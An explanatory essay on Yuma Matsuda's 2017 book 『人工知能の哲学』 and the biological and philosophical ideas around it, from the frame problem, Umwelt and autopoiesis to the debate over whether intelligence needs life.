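# Yuma Matsuda's 『人工知能の哲学』 (2017): intelligence understood through life

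## What is 『人工知能の哲学』, and what does it argue?

*人工知能の哲学* is a Japanese book about the nature of intelligence by the engineer Yuma Matsuda (松田雄馬). Its full title translates as "The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: Unravelling the Mystery of Intelligence from Life". Tokai University Press published the 232-page book in April 2017. According to the publisher's summary, Matsuda treats intelligence as elusive, approaches it from the standpoint of life, and warns against building a society on artificial intelligence (AI).

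Most of the prefectural libraries that hold the book classify it under AI, which Japanese librarians treat as a branch of information science. Toyama's library classifies it under the philosophy of science. Both classifications make sense, since Matsuda is an engineer writing about a philosophical question.

### Matsuda's career

Matsuda was born in Tokushima Prefecture in 1982. He studied global engineering, which covers civil, environmental and resource engineering, at Kyoto University. He earned a master's degree in applied mathematics at the university's Graduate School of Informatics, and he holds a doctorate in engineering. He then joined the central research laboratories of the electronics company NEC, where he did joint research with the MIT Media Lab. He also launched a project with Tohoku University on "brainware" (ブレインウェア), computers modelled on the brain. By the time the book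 appeared, he headed the company iCubator (アイキュベータ), according to the National Diet Library's catalogue entry on him, *松田, 雄馬, 1982-* (2017). He returned to the social side of artificial intelligence in *人工知能に未来を託せますか* (2020) ("Can We Entrust the Future to AI?").

When Matsuda wrote the book's account of what computers are, he had already worked on an alternative to the usual design through the brainware project. An ordinary digital computer keeps its memory and processor apart and moves data between them. In a brain, the same connections both store and process, and brain-style hardware copies this arrangement. The project put Matsuda on the less fashionable side of a division within AI. Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017), in *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI*, a discussion paper for a government-backed economics institute, contrasted "big-data AI", which was practical and in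 vogue, with "neuromorphic" or brain-imitating AI, which had hardly reached practical use. They expected neuromorphic AI to become the core of the field in the longer run.

### The Japanese AI boom of the 2010s

The book came out during Japan's "third AI boom" (第三次人工知能ブーム). In *人工知能の倫理* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), a paper for a government council, Kukita (2017) dated the earlier booms to the 1950s and the 1980s. Both times, results fell short of inflated expectations and research entered a "winter". Kukita attributed the new attention to the success of deep learning, a way of training many-layered networks of simple calculating units, and to sharp gains at chess, shogi and quizzes. He also thought this boom was different because companies and public bodies were already using AI in fields from medicine to policing. Expectations went well beyond these uses. In *次世代人工知能の構想Ⅰ* (2019),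 a study of next-generation AI, the Institute for Future Engineering recalled that Japanese media in the mid-2010s had treated AI as all-powerful.

Much of the excitement concerned the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and then improves itself beyond human control. The argument is that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a still better one, and so on. If each generation takes half as long to build as the one before, any number of generations fits within twice the time the first one took. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may instead become very slow. Much of the dispute is about which of these is closer to the truth.

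The American futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted conscious machines by around 2029 and the singularity by around 2045. Takuya Matsuda (2014), a different Matsuda from the author of the 2017 book, reported these forecasts to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in *2045年問題* ("The Year 2045 Problem"). That December, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a New Year feature, *人類とICTの未来* (2014) ("The Future of Humanity and ICT"), under the question of whether only thirty years were left. Wider public interest followed in 2015. A preface to a book on the philosophy of the information society, which Keiso Biblio (2016) posted online, dates the start of singularity talk to that year, when SoftBank's household robot Pepper also went on general sale. In September 2015, the Japanese edition of *WIRED* held a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo with official support from the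 Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Tickets sold out quickly and more than 600 people came, *WIRED* Japan's largest crowd to date, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015).

Some researchers thought the way to advance AI was to copy the brain. In the interview *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか* ("What Happens When AI Surpasses Humankind?"), Yamakawa (2015), head of the AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, described how advances in deep learning and neuroscience led him and two colleagues to start discussing in 2013 whether brain-like AI had become feasible. Their discussions led to a study group on "whole brain architecture". One of the two colleagues was Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. In a preface on Keiso Biblio, Takayuki Suzuki (2024) quoted Matsuo's 2015 view that deep learning might break through AI's basic limits.

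Matsuda was not the only writer to turn from computers to life. Iba (2017), in *Jinkouchinou no souhatsu* ("The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence"), published a month after Matsuda's book, questioned whether statistical learning and deep learning would suffice for human-like AI, and looked to evolution. The game developer Yoichiro Miyake had already approached AI through philosophy. Miyake (2016), in *人工知能のための哲学塾* ("A Philosophy School for Artificial Intelligence"), asked when AI would begin to have a subjective world of its own. These writers were also debating a loosely defined term. Hitoshi Matsubara, then president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Japan SPOTLIGHT in 2016 that even experts had no clear definition of AI. The scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had named their field without defining it.

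### Terms the argument needs

Computation here means transforming symbols or numbers by fixed rules, as a digital computer does. For example, a child who knows the rule for carrying in long addition can add two ten-digit numbers correctly without knowing what the numbers represent. A computer applies similar rules to strings of zeros and ones, billions of times a second.

Neural networks can look like an exception, because they learn. They are not one, and a single artificial neuron is enough to show why. It takes some inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and gives the output 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise:

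output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, else 0

With inputs of 1 and 0, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and b = −0.5, the total is 0.1, so the output is 1. If the right answer was 0, a simple learning rule lowers b and the weight of every active input by a fixed step, say 0.2. Now w₁ is 0.4 and b is −0.7, so the total is −0.3 and the output is 0, which is correct. Deep learning applies a more refined rule of this kind to many weights in many layers. The weights change as the network learns, but the rule that changes them stays the same and each step is arithmetic, so a learning network is still computing on the definition above.

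A nerve cell in the brain resembles an artificial neuron in that it gathers signals from other cells and fires when they are strong enough. But a nerve cell is also alive. It takes in nutrients, repairs itself and can die, and an artificial neuron does none of these things.

The American philosopher John Searle distinguished weak from strong AI in 1980. As *人工知能と現代哲学* ("Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy"; Morioka, 2019) explains it, a weak AI is a computer that can behave as if it were thinking cleverly. A strong AI really thinks as people do, so a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, with understanding and other mental states. The distinction depends on whether the computer has a mind, not on how powerful it is. A program that beats every human at every game might still be weak AI if nothing in it understands what a game is.

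Morioka begins his survey with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to tell which facts matter in an open situation without checking them all. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a puzzle in logic: a program that keeps track of what an action changes must also keep track of everything the action doesn't change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later illustrated the problem with a story about robots. The first robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting another proof about how the wagon's wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. They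 build a third robot with instructions to ignore whatever is irrelevant, and it sits outside the room going through the thousands of things it has to ignore.

Thirty facts, each of which may or may not change, allow more than a billion combinations, and an ordinary room contains far more than thirty facts. Chess also has a huge number of positions, but its rules settle in advance what can matter, and no such rules exist for a room. People cope with rooms all day without noticing a problem, which is why the frame problem became a standard place to look for something that humans have and computers lack.

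Self-organization (自己組織化) is the rise of ordered patterns from interactions among parts, with no outside controller or blueprint. Heating a thin layer of oil evenly from below makes the oil at the bottom lighter, so it starts to rise while cooler oil sinks from the top. Each moving patch drags its neighbours along. Once the temperature difference is large enough, small random currents reinforce one another and the surface settles into a regular pattern of cells, often hexagons. The heat comes from outside, but nothing outside the oil specifies the pattern. A computer can simulate this process by applying rules to numbers, whereas the oil forms the pattern without applying any rules. People dispute whether that difference has anything to do with intelligence.

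### The argument

Matsuda opens with a foreword and then a chapter called "What is 'artificial intelligence'?". The chapter's first heading covers three AI booms that began with the computer, which he writes both as the English loanword コンピュータ and, in brackets, as 計算機, "calculating machine". The next headings cover neural networks, learning, and then the nerve cells of the brain. This order suggests that he counts all technology descended from the calculating machine as artificial intelligence, including learning networks, rather than reserving the name for some future machine with a mind. The quotation marks around "artificial intelligence" are only weak evidence that he doubts the label, because Japanese writers often use such marks to pick out a key term.

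The evidence for how the rest of the book proceeds is its subtitle and the publisher's summary, which both suggest that it moves towards life. How Matsuda gets there from the brain has to be inferred. The heading on nerve cells would fit an argument that engineers copied the cell's signalling but left out the fact that it is alive. It would fit a textbook introduction just as well, since the artificial neuron took its name and basic idea from the real one.

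It is also unclear from the summary exactly what computers lack. If intelligence is best understood through life, and the book ends with a warning about AI, then what they lack presumably has to do with being alive. Self-organization and the ability to cope with open situations are obvious candidates, but neither term appears in the subtitle or the summary, so calling either one the book's central claim would be a guess.

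With the inferred steps marked, the argument looks like this:

1. What people call artificial intelligence is a line of technology that starts from the computer, a calculating machine, and has come through three booms. Learning networks belong to it. (From the headings of chapter one; that the networks belong to the same line is an inference from their order.)
2. Intelligence is hard to pin down, and life is the standpoint from which to understand it. (From the subtitle and the summary.)
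3. Calculating machines lack something that living things have and that intelligence depends on. (Inference.)
4. A society built on AI would rely on such machines for work that needs what they lack. (Inference.)
5. Therefore people should be wary of building a society on AI. (The warning is in the summary; the "therefore" is an inference.)

The argument depends most on premises 3 and 4, which are both wholly inferred. Premise 2 is advice about how to study intelligence and does not by itself imply premise 3. Someone could believe that studying living things is the best way to learn what intelligence is and still expect engineers to build it once they have learned. Premise 4 needs a different kind of support, about what governments and companies intend to hand over to machines, because premise 3 would be little cause for concern in a society that used AI only to sort parcels.

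Premise 3 could mean that no machine can ever be intelligent, or only that computers of the kind in use in 2017 are not. Matsuda's publisher attributes neither claim to him. The warning needs only the weaker claim, because if existing machines lack something essential, that is reason enough to hesitate before making society depend on them, whatever engineers may build later. Matsuda's career slightly supports this weaker reading, since someone who launches a project to build brain-like computers presumably thinks the usual design can be improved. But he may have concluded afterwards that no design would work, or he may never have expected brainware to produce a mind. It is therefore fair to read the book as a warning about AI as it then existed, but this evidence doesn't establish that Matsuda thought machine intelligence was impossible.

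In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. By 1968 neither prediction was close to coming true. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus responded in 1972 with two claims, which Suzuki quotes in his preface on Keiso Biblio. Dreyfus argued that every form of intelligent behaviour involves human abilities that nobody can program, and he forecast that AI research would make hardly any further significant progress. Progress after 1972 refuted the forecast. The claim about what nobody can program is harder to test, because a defender can always reply that a new machine only behaves as if it were intelligent. If Matsuda is read as saying "never", he could be making either claim, but the summary supports neither.

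There is even less evidence of the book's view on the singularity. The word is absent from the subtitle, the summary and the opening headings, although readers of a book on AI published in Japan in 2017 would almost certainly have heard it. The summary's warning about people choosing to build their society on AI is independent of the fear that machines will leave people no choice. Premise 3, that computers lack something essential to intelligence, rules out the singularity only if the missing thing is needed for performance. If it is a mind in Searle's sense, a machine without one could still design a better successor.

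## Which biological and philosophical ideas does the argument rest on?

No public source confirms which thinkers Matsuda drew on. The National Diet Library's entry lists only the book's opening headings, which name no thinkers or experiments. The likely candidates are therefore parallels rather than confirmed sources. A Japanese engineer could easily have come across these ideas by 2017, and they would help explain how a book about life ends in a warning about AI.

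Two of the candidates are Japanese biophysicists. Hiroshi Shimizu (清水博) asked how the parts of a living thing coordinate, and wrote about *ba* (場, "place"), the shared setting in which they do so. Masafumi Yano (矢野雅文) worked at Tohoku University, which was Matsuda's partner in the brainware project. This makes Yano a plausible influence, but it is weak evidence that the book draws on his work. The idea of *ba* had also reached robotics by 2012, when Nakada's *Autonomous Robots and Ba* connected it with how robots come to adapt their behaviour to their surroundings.

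### Order without a controller

Two metronomes are enough to show how self-organization works. The example is a standard one from physics, and nothing links it to Matsuda's book.

Stand the metronomes on a board that can slide a little. Each swing nudges the board, and the board nudges the other metronome. Suppose the fast one would run at 1.1 on its own and the slow one at 0.9, measured in radians per tenth of a second (a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees). Call the fast metronome's lead φ, the difference between their natural speeds Δω, and the strength of the nudging K. A simple model of the pair is:

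dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the lead grows. The difference in speed increases the lead, while the nudges slow the leader and speed up the follower.

Here Δω is 0.2. Let K be 0.4. At a lead of 10 degrees the rate is 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13, so the lead grows. At 60 degrees it is 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, so the lead shrinks. At 30 degrees the sine is one half, the two terms cancel, and the lead stays where it is. Both metronomes now run at 1.0, a speed that neither had alone and that nobody set. (The terms also cancel at 150 degrees, but there the slightest disturbance grows until the pair end up at 30.)

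If K is 0.1, the nudges can slow the growth of the lead by at most 0.1, which is not enough to offset 0.2. The fast metronome laps the slow one about every 3.6 seconds, compared with 3.1 if they stood on separate tables. Because a sine never exceeds 1, the pair can fall into step only if |Δω| ≤ K.

Something similar may happen in the brain. Groups of cells in the visual cortex fire in rhythms of 30 to 80 cycles a second. Karimian and colleagues, in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, treated these groups as weakly coupled oscillators. Differences between neighbouring parts of an image corresponded to Δω, and coupling weakened with distance across the cortex. When people had to pick out a figure from a textured background, their success followed the model's predictions. This is some evidence that synchrony helps the brain group visual input,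 though a model that predicts behaviour may still have the wrong mechanism.

### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a single giant cell with many nuclei. It has no neurons, but Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth reported in *Nature* in 2000 that it could find a short path through a maze.

The researchers cut a maze out of plastic film, laid it on damp agar jelly, and placed pieces of slime mould along the corridors. The pieces spread and merged into one organism that filled the maze. The researchers then put a block of food at each end. Four routes joined the blocks, because the maze offered one choice between stretches of 41 and 33 millimetres and another between stretches of 44 and 45. After about four hours, the organism had begun to withdraw from the dead ends, and after about eight, a thick tube connected the food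 blocks. The tube always followed the 33-millimetre stretch rather than the 41. It followed the 44 and the 45 about equally often, since its bends obscured the one-millimetre difference.

Nakagaki and the mathematician Ryo Kobayashi worked on a mathematical model of how the organism does this. Fluid streams back and forth through its tubes, and tubes that carry more fluid widen while the others shrink. Suppose two equally wide tubes join the same food blocks, one twice as long as the other. The short one carries 2/3 of the flow. In a simplified version of the model, each tube's capacity then adjusts to match its share of the flow. The short tube next carries 4/5, then 8/9, then 16/17, until the long one has almost vanished, though no part of the organism measures or compares the routes.

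The slime mould experiment shows that a body without a nervous system can settle on an efficient path, but it is much weaker evidence of intelligence. The researchers had already spread the organism through the whole maze, so it never had to search for the food or remember where it had been. According to Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy*, the English version of his 2019 survey, Nakagaki and Kobayashi themselves call what the slime mould does "calculation", though rough and quick rather than exact. The organism applies no rules to symbols, so it isn't computing in the strict sense. But a computer can run the tube model and get the same path, so if finding short paths this way counts as intelligence, computers have it too.

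Behaviour can also be useful without having a purpose. The philosopher Hideo Kawamoto, in *自然知能とソフト・ロボット* ("Natural Intelligence and Soft Robots"), discusses Darwin's study of earthworms. The worms eat their way through the soil for food, which loosens and aerates it. This benefits farmers, though the worms don't intend it. The slime mould's tube is a little different because it benefits the slime mould itself, which can feed at both blocks while keeping less of its body in corridors with no food.

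### The world as it matters to an animal

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) thought that even very simple animals have a point of view. He called this the *Umwelt* (環世界), the world as it matters to a particular animal, given what it can sense and do. Feiten explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that Uexküll meant a world of subjective experience, private to each creature but with a structure largely determined by its species. The idea owes a good deal to Kant, who argued that the human mind shapes the world it experiences. Hayanagi (2024) recounts in *ユクスキュル『理論生物学』における主体の概念について* ("On the Concept of the Subject in Uexküll's *Theoretical Biology*") that Uexküll wanted biology to extend Kant's work to the role of the body and to other animals. Han and Sun (2025), in *Reinterpreting Uexküll's concept of Umwelt*, trace the same idealist roots back through Leibniz to Plato.

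The best-known example, from Uexküll's *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, is the tick. It waits on a twig, unable to see or hear, and drops when it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a bare patch of skin and bites. It will drink any liquid of the right temperature, not only blood. The colour of the fur and the noise of the forest are not part of its Umwelt. The wait can be very long, and Uexküll reported that ticks had survived for eighteen years without food.

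A tick never faces the frame problem, because it ignores nearly everything. But an engineer could build a robot with a gas sensor, a thermometer and a bumper that follows the same few rules. Morioka discusses similar machines in his Japanese original. Designers of robot vacuum cleaners narrow the situation in advance so that the frame problem doesn't arise, and he doesn't count that as solving it. Evolution has narrowed the tick's situation in the same way.

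Uexküll would have replied that the smell means something to the tick, while the robot only reacts. Takahashi (2001), in *環境に＜応答＞する身体* ("The Body That Responds to Its Environment"), likewise denies that organisms are machines for producing the right response to a stimulus, and extends the point to earthworms. They may both be right, but we can't tell from behaviour, since the tick and the robot do the same things.

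AI researchers in Japan already knew Uexküll's concept of the Umwelt. Nakashima (2012), in *主体と環世界* ("Embodiment of an Agent as the Umwelt"), told the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence that intelligence arises from the interaction between an agent and its environment, and that this interaction is the Umwelt. Matsuda could therefore have come across Uexküll within his own field.

The American psychologist James Gibson had a related idea, the affordance, which is an action the environment makes possible for an animal. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren tested this idea with stairs. Tall and short people alike judged that they could climb a step without using their hands if it was no higher than about 0.88 of their leg length. For someone with 80-centimetre legs, the limit is about 70 centimetres. An affordance therefore depends on both the body and its surroundings, and other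 people can measure it, unlike a private Umwelt. Sako (2009), in *アフォーダンスと技術* ("Affordances and Technology"), argues more generally that psychologists should study a living, moving thing and its environment together.

Sepúlveda–Pedro notes in *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances* (2021) that Gibson's other basic concept was ecological information. Animals find this information in their surroundings. As an animal walks, for example, nearby objects move across its view faster than distant ones. This would make the frame problem easier, because an animal that perceives a step as climbable doesn't have to deduce that from a list of facts. But whether a step is climbable depends on leg length, and a walking robot has legs too. Gibson therefore gives a reason to think that intelligence needs a body, but not that the body must be alive.

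### What a cell has at stake

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that what makes a body alive is autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces its own parts and boundary. A bacterium, for example, takes in nutrients through its membrane. Enzymes inside turn some of them into fatty molecules, which become new membrane, and others into new enzymes. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on working. Frank points out in *Why organisms are more than machines* that the cell needs the membrane to function and also makes it by functioning. If the membrane tears badly enough, the contents drift apart and can no longer repair it.

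This is a much stricter condition than self-organization. The hexagons in heated oil form by themselves, but they don't produce the oil or the pan. A car factory produces complicated things, but it doesn't usually produce car factories.

In the 1980s, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described organisms as networks in which every process depends on others inside the same network, and claimed to show that no computer simulation could fully capture their behaviour. Other theorists have disputed the proof, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues published a computable version of Rosen's closed network. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Morioka quotes, makes the more modest claim that computers can model metabolism but can't instantiate it. A program can track every molecule in a bacterium without digesting any sugar. This is hard to deny, but whether it matters depends on whether thinking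 is more like digestion or more like arithmetic, where a simulation gives real answers.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, once a student of Martin Heidegger, offered a reason to think that metabolism does matter. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he starts from the fact that an organism keeps replacing its matter. A stone lasts because its atoms stay put. A cell lasts only if its atoms keep changing, so it has a kind of independence from any particular matter and a constant need for more. Jonas called this "needful freedom". His argument about survival goes roughly like this:

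1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings.
2. The exchange can fail, and then the organism dies.
3. So some events are good for the organism and others are bad for it, whatever an observer happens to think.
4. So the organism has a purpose of its own, which is at least to stay alive.

Morioka discusses at length the work on AI by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, who used Jonas's ideas to contrast organisms with machines. An organism has to act to exist, whereas a robot can act but would exist even if it didn't. Someone can also switch a robot off and later switch it on again.

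The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Clinics freeze human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where metabolism stops, and thaw them years later. An organism dies for good when it loses its structure, and losing its structure would put an end to a robot as well. The step from 3 to 4 is also doubtful. Oxygen is good for a candle flame in the sense that the flame goes out without it, but nobody thinks this matters to the flame. Jonas needs to show how a cell differs from the flame. Autopoiesis may supply a difference, since a flame doesn't build its own boundary, but it is hard to see why building a boundary should make anything matter to the builder.

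Frank recounts Jonas's further argument that a mind that knew the position and velocity of every particle in the universe, and could calculate all their future movements, still couldn't tell a living body from a fresh corpse. Jonas thought that no momentary arrangement of particles contains what makes a body alive. In his words, "Life can be known only by life." But such a mind could follow the particles over time and notice that the living body keeps its shape while replacing its matter, whereas the corpse decays. The only thing it might miss is what being alive feels like. Jonas held that even bacteria have some such feeling, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already agree with him about that.

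### From Heidegger to slime mould

Morioka combines these ideas into one argument about the frame problem. He doesn't cite Matsuda, but his survey is the clearest Japanese example of how someone might argue from ideas about life to a shortcoming in computers.

Morioka begins with a robot waiter that runs into the frame problem, as Dennett's robots do, although a high-school student can do the job after a few simple instructions. He thinks people can do this because they draw on tacit knowledge, judge for themselves what is important, and ignore everything else. Hitoshi Matsubara had argued in 1990 that no agent with limited capacity, human or machine, can solve the frame problem completely. Matsubara wanted to know why people seem so untroubled by it.

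Heidegger's answer, as Hubert Dreyfus developed it, is that people experience things as already meaningful, rather than starting with bare facts. A carpenter reaches for a hammer as something that belongs with the nails and the job, without first seeing a lump of metal on a stick and working out what it is for. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had started from meaningless objects and tried to add the meaning afterwards. In 2007 he reviewed some attempts to do better. Rodney Brooks built robots that consulted their sensors continually instead of an internal model of the world, an approach the Roomba vacuum cleaner also uses. But these robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Philip Agre and David Chapman's game-playing program Pengi dealt with objects according to their role in the action. Dreyfus objected that someone who wants to leave feels drawn to go through a door,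 and that nothing in Pengi corresponded to this experience. He concluded that a program would need a model of a body very like a human one, with needs, pains and a cultural background.

Froese and Ziemke saw the frame problem as the problem of how to make things significant from the machine's own perspective and not only from its designer's. Following Jonas, they argued that only something that has to keep itself in existence has problems of its own. They suggested that researchers should first understand intelligence at the level of bacteria, and perhaps put a colony of microbes in a robot and let the colony's condition influence the robot's controls.

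Morioka himself adds the example of slime mould. He presumes that it has already solved the frame problem, since he expects that it would reshape itself to meet any new difficulty. He also cites Kobayashi, who observes that animals cope with unfamiliar environments while most robots can't, and thinks this is partly because control is spread throughout an animal's body. If that is right, people may solve the frame problem more in their bodies than in their brains, and Dreyfus was wrong to ask for anything so human. Morioka provisionally concludes that the answer lies in biocomputers, such as slime mould with tiny processors or artificial DNA inside it. He wants researchers to do such work only under strict containment, in case the enhanced slime mould escapes and spreads.

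The step to slime mould is the weakest part of the argument. The maze contained food, damp jelly and dry plastic, so the experimenters had narrowed the situation at least as much as the designer of a vacuum cleaner does. The experiment didn't test whether the organism would cope with any new difficulty, so that claim is a guess. Morioka also concedes that Brooks's robots had decentralized control and still failed, so spreading control around the body can't be enough. His argument therefore needs metabolism to make the difference, and the main evidence that it does is that living things cope and the machines of the time didn't. Since Morioka hopes to build a computer that is partly alive, his argument fits the weaker reading of Matsuda, that existing computers lack something future machines might have.

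### Self-organizing, alive, intelligent

All of these ideas support premise 2 of Matsuda's argument, that intelligence should be understood from the standpoint of life. They support it with examples, such as the tick's Umwelt and the slime mould's tubes, that someone who studied only calculating machines would probably never have thought of.

Autopoiesis and Jonas's account of metabolism support the first half of premise 3, that calculating machines lack something living things have, since ordinary computers don't make their own parts. Even this support depends on what "alive" means. Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, argues that AI is already alive by any working definition that draws on biology, though it doesn't meet Maturana and Varela's definition. Others, who hold that life is itself computation, would reject the premise.

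The second half, that intelligence depends on the missing thing, has much less support. Grass is alive, makes its own parts and can die, but few people would call it intelligent, so being alive is not enough. Frank points out that the only systems that indisputably display intelligence are alive. But until inventors built the first mechanical calculators in the seventeenth century, the only things that could do long addition were alive too. Research on living tissue doesn't necessarily support the claim either. The biologist Michael Levin's laboratory briefly disrupted the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells, and the worm grew a second head in place of its tail, with no change to its genes. When the researchers cut off both heads, two grew back. Levin thinks cells have minds of a sort, but McCormick reports in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* that Levin thinks the same of some computer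 algorithms.

That leaves the frame problem as the main argument for the second half of premise 3. It is also the only one of these ideas that bears directly on premise 4, about relying on machines for work that needs what they lack. Nursing and policing are full of situations that nobody planned for, and a machine that can't tell what matters in them would be dangerous to rely on. But this objection is about performance, so it wouldn't apply to a machine with no metabolism that learned to cope with such situations. The remaining objection would be that the machine has nothing of its own at stake, and Jonas's argument doesn't show that this would make it any worse at the job.

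## How was the book received, and does its argument hold up?

A limited search found no newspaper, journal or signed blog reviews of *人工知能の哲学*, and no reader comments or academic citations. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists copies in eleven public libraries, ten of them prefectural and one run by the city of Sapporo. Some librarians evidently thought the book worth buying, but the catalogue doesn't show how many people borrowed it or what they thought of it.

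Two surveys where the book might have appeared do not mention it. Kukita reviewed recent writing on AI for a government council in November 2017, seven months after the book came out, but he was looking for work on ethics, law and society, and he warned that he could cover only some of a very large number of books. Morioka's 2019 paper is closer to Matsuda's subject, but its references are nearly all to philosophers and to scientists writing about their own research. The omission is therefore little evidence of whether Matsuda's argument is good. It does suggest that the book had not become a standard reference for Japanese philosophers of AI.

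### Matsuda's later books

In 2018 Matsuda published *人工知能はなぜ椅子に座れないのか* ("Why Can't Artificial Intelligence Sit on a Chair?"). The title would suit an argument about affordances, because a chair is a seat only for a body that bends in the right places and gets tired. But the title alone doesn't show that Matsuda made that argument.

There is more evidence about Matsuda's 2020 book, which the National Diet Library lists as *人工知能に未来を託せますか*, with a subtitle that means "Thinking from Its Birth and Changes". The prologue, "Something Is Wrong", is about his unease as a researcher and engineer. Its headings include the homogenization of society, the American frontier spirit, and creativity. The first chapter traces AI back to automatic calculation and the mechanization of logic, whereas the 2017 book began with the computer. A heading that means "period of disillusionment" follows deep learning.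 If Matsuda meant that the third boom would fade as the first two had, he was wrong.

Homogenization is a reason for caution that the publisher's summary of the 2017 book doesn't give. Suppose a doctor misses a certain rare disease one time in ten, and a patient sees two doctors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same diagnostic program, which also misses the disease one time in ten, they both miss it one time in ten and the second opinion adds nothing. This happens even though the program is as accurate as either doctor, and it would happen whether or not the program were alive. If this was what worried Matsuda by 2020, his warning depended less on premise 3, that computers lack something living things have and intelligence needs.

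No statement by Matsuda about generative AI has come to light, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT and its successors changed his mind.

### Toru Nishigaki's version of the argument

Toru Nishigaki (西垣通), an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, has a background similar to Matsuda's. He trained as an engineer and developed computer systems at Hitachi before turning to the theory of information. He also states explicitly the step that Matsuda leaves readers to infer. According to Kukita's summary, Nishigaki argues in his 2016 book on big data and AI that living things are autopoietic, meaning they make themselves, while people make machines, which only follow human orders. He concludes that a machine can imitate some of what human intelligence does, but can't have emotions or purposes, understand what symbols mean, or judge a situation appropriately.

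The point about makers and orders is weak. Breeders shaped the sheepdog over many generations and it follows a shepherd's orders, but it still wants things for itself, such as food. The argument therefore depends on autopoiesis. Nishigaki also thought that people believe in superintelligence because they mistake human beings for a kind of physical machine, an error he traced to a peculiarly Western view of the world. Even if he is right about where the idea came from, its origin doesn't show that it is false.

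Nishigaki returned to the subject in *AI原論* (2018), whose subtitle means "The Rule of God and Human Freedom". Yamamoto's fourteen-page review, *Nishigaki, Toru, AI genron* (2019), appeared in Yamaguchi University's philosophy journal. According to Yamamoto, the book examines what AI is, what it can and can't do, and what its goals are, from the standpoint of both technology and philosophy. In *AI人類学* ("AI Anthropology", 2026), Nishigaki asks whether the explosive spread of chatbots will make humanity happy.

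Nishigaki's list of what machines can't do mixes two kinds of claim. Observers can check whether a machine judges a situation appropriately, but it is much harder for them to check whether it has purposes. Matsuda's premise 3 could be either kind of claim, and the objections to it apply differently depending on which it is.

### Does intelligence need life?

Frank's observation that the only indisputably intelligent systems are alive looks like good evidence that intelligence needs life. How good it is depends on how likely we would be to see the same thing if intelligence didn't need life. In the usual notation, where P stands for probability:

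odds afterwards = odds before × P(all known cases are alive | intelligence needs life) ÷ P(all known cases are alive | it doesn't)

The first probability is 1, and the second is also close to 1 for any time before engineers started building computers. Natural selection works only on things that reproduce, and nothing else was producing complicated problem-solvers, so the early cases would almost certainly all have been alive even if intelligence doesn't need life. If we put the second probability at 0.95, someone who starts out undecided should end up about 51 per cent confident that intelligence needs life. Adding more species barely raises that figure. Octopuses evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, which suggests that intelligence doesn't need one particular kind of brain, but both lineages were already alive, so the comparison adds little evidence about whether it needs life.

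A defender of Matsuda therefore needs to explain why life would matter, and the best available reason concerns purposes. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, whose work Morioka discusses, point out that an observer can describe a system as pursuing a goal even if the goal isn't the system's own. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the goal belongs to the householder. Froese and Ziemke think a goal is a system's own only if it arises from within the system.

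That condition is hard to apply to people, because evolution made us feel hunger, and parents and teachers gave us many of our other aims. A better test may be who suffers when the goal isn't met. When a thermostat fails, the householder gets cold, whereas a person who fails to eat is the one who starves. This test is close to Jonas's account of metabolism, and the candle flame is a problem for both.

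The reply does show that the objection isn't decisive, since life might be necessary for having purposes even if it isn't necessary for solving problems. Margaret Boden, whom Morioka also quotes, said that strong AI is impossible if a mind requires metabolism, but she didn't claim to have established that it does.

Someone can also doubt that computation explains the mind without concluding that machines lack one. Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, calls traditional computational accounts of life and thought insufficient, but also rejects a sharp division between organisms and machines. He asks where the form and behaviour of newly engineered creatures come from, since natural selection has not shaped them as whole creatures. He answers that they come from a space of non-physical patterns, like the truths of mathematics. In his view, some of these patterns are kinds of minds, and physical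 things, whether natural or built, express them to various degrees. That is a lot to accept in order to explain some unusual organisms. But if his view is even possible, "computers have no minds" does not follow from "minds are more than computation", because a computer might also be more than the computation it carries out.

### Is life itself computation?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, raises a different objection to premise 3. In *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that prediction is fundamental to life as well as to brains, that AI is a natural consequence of evolution, and that life is computation. If life is computation, it makes little sense to say that computers lack what living things have because they merely compute.

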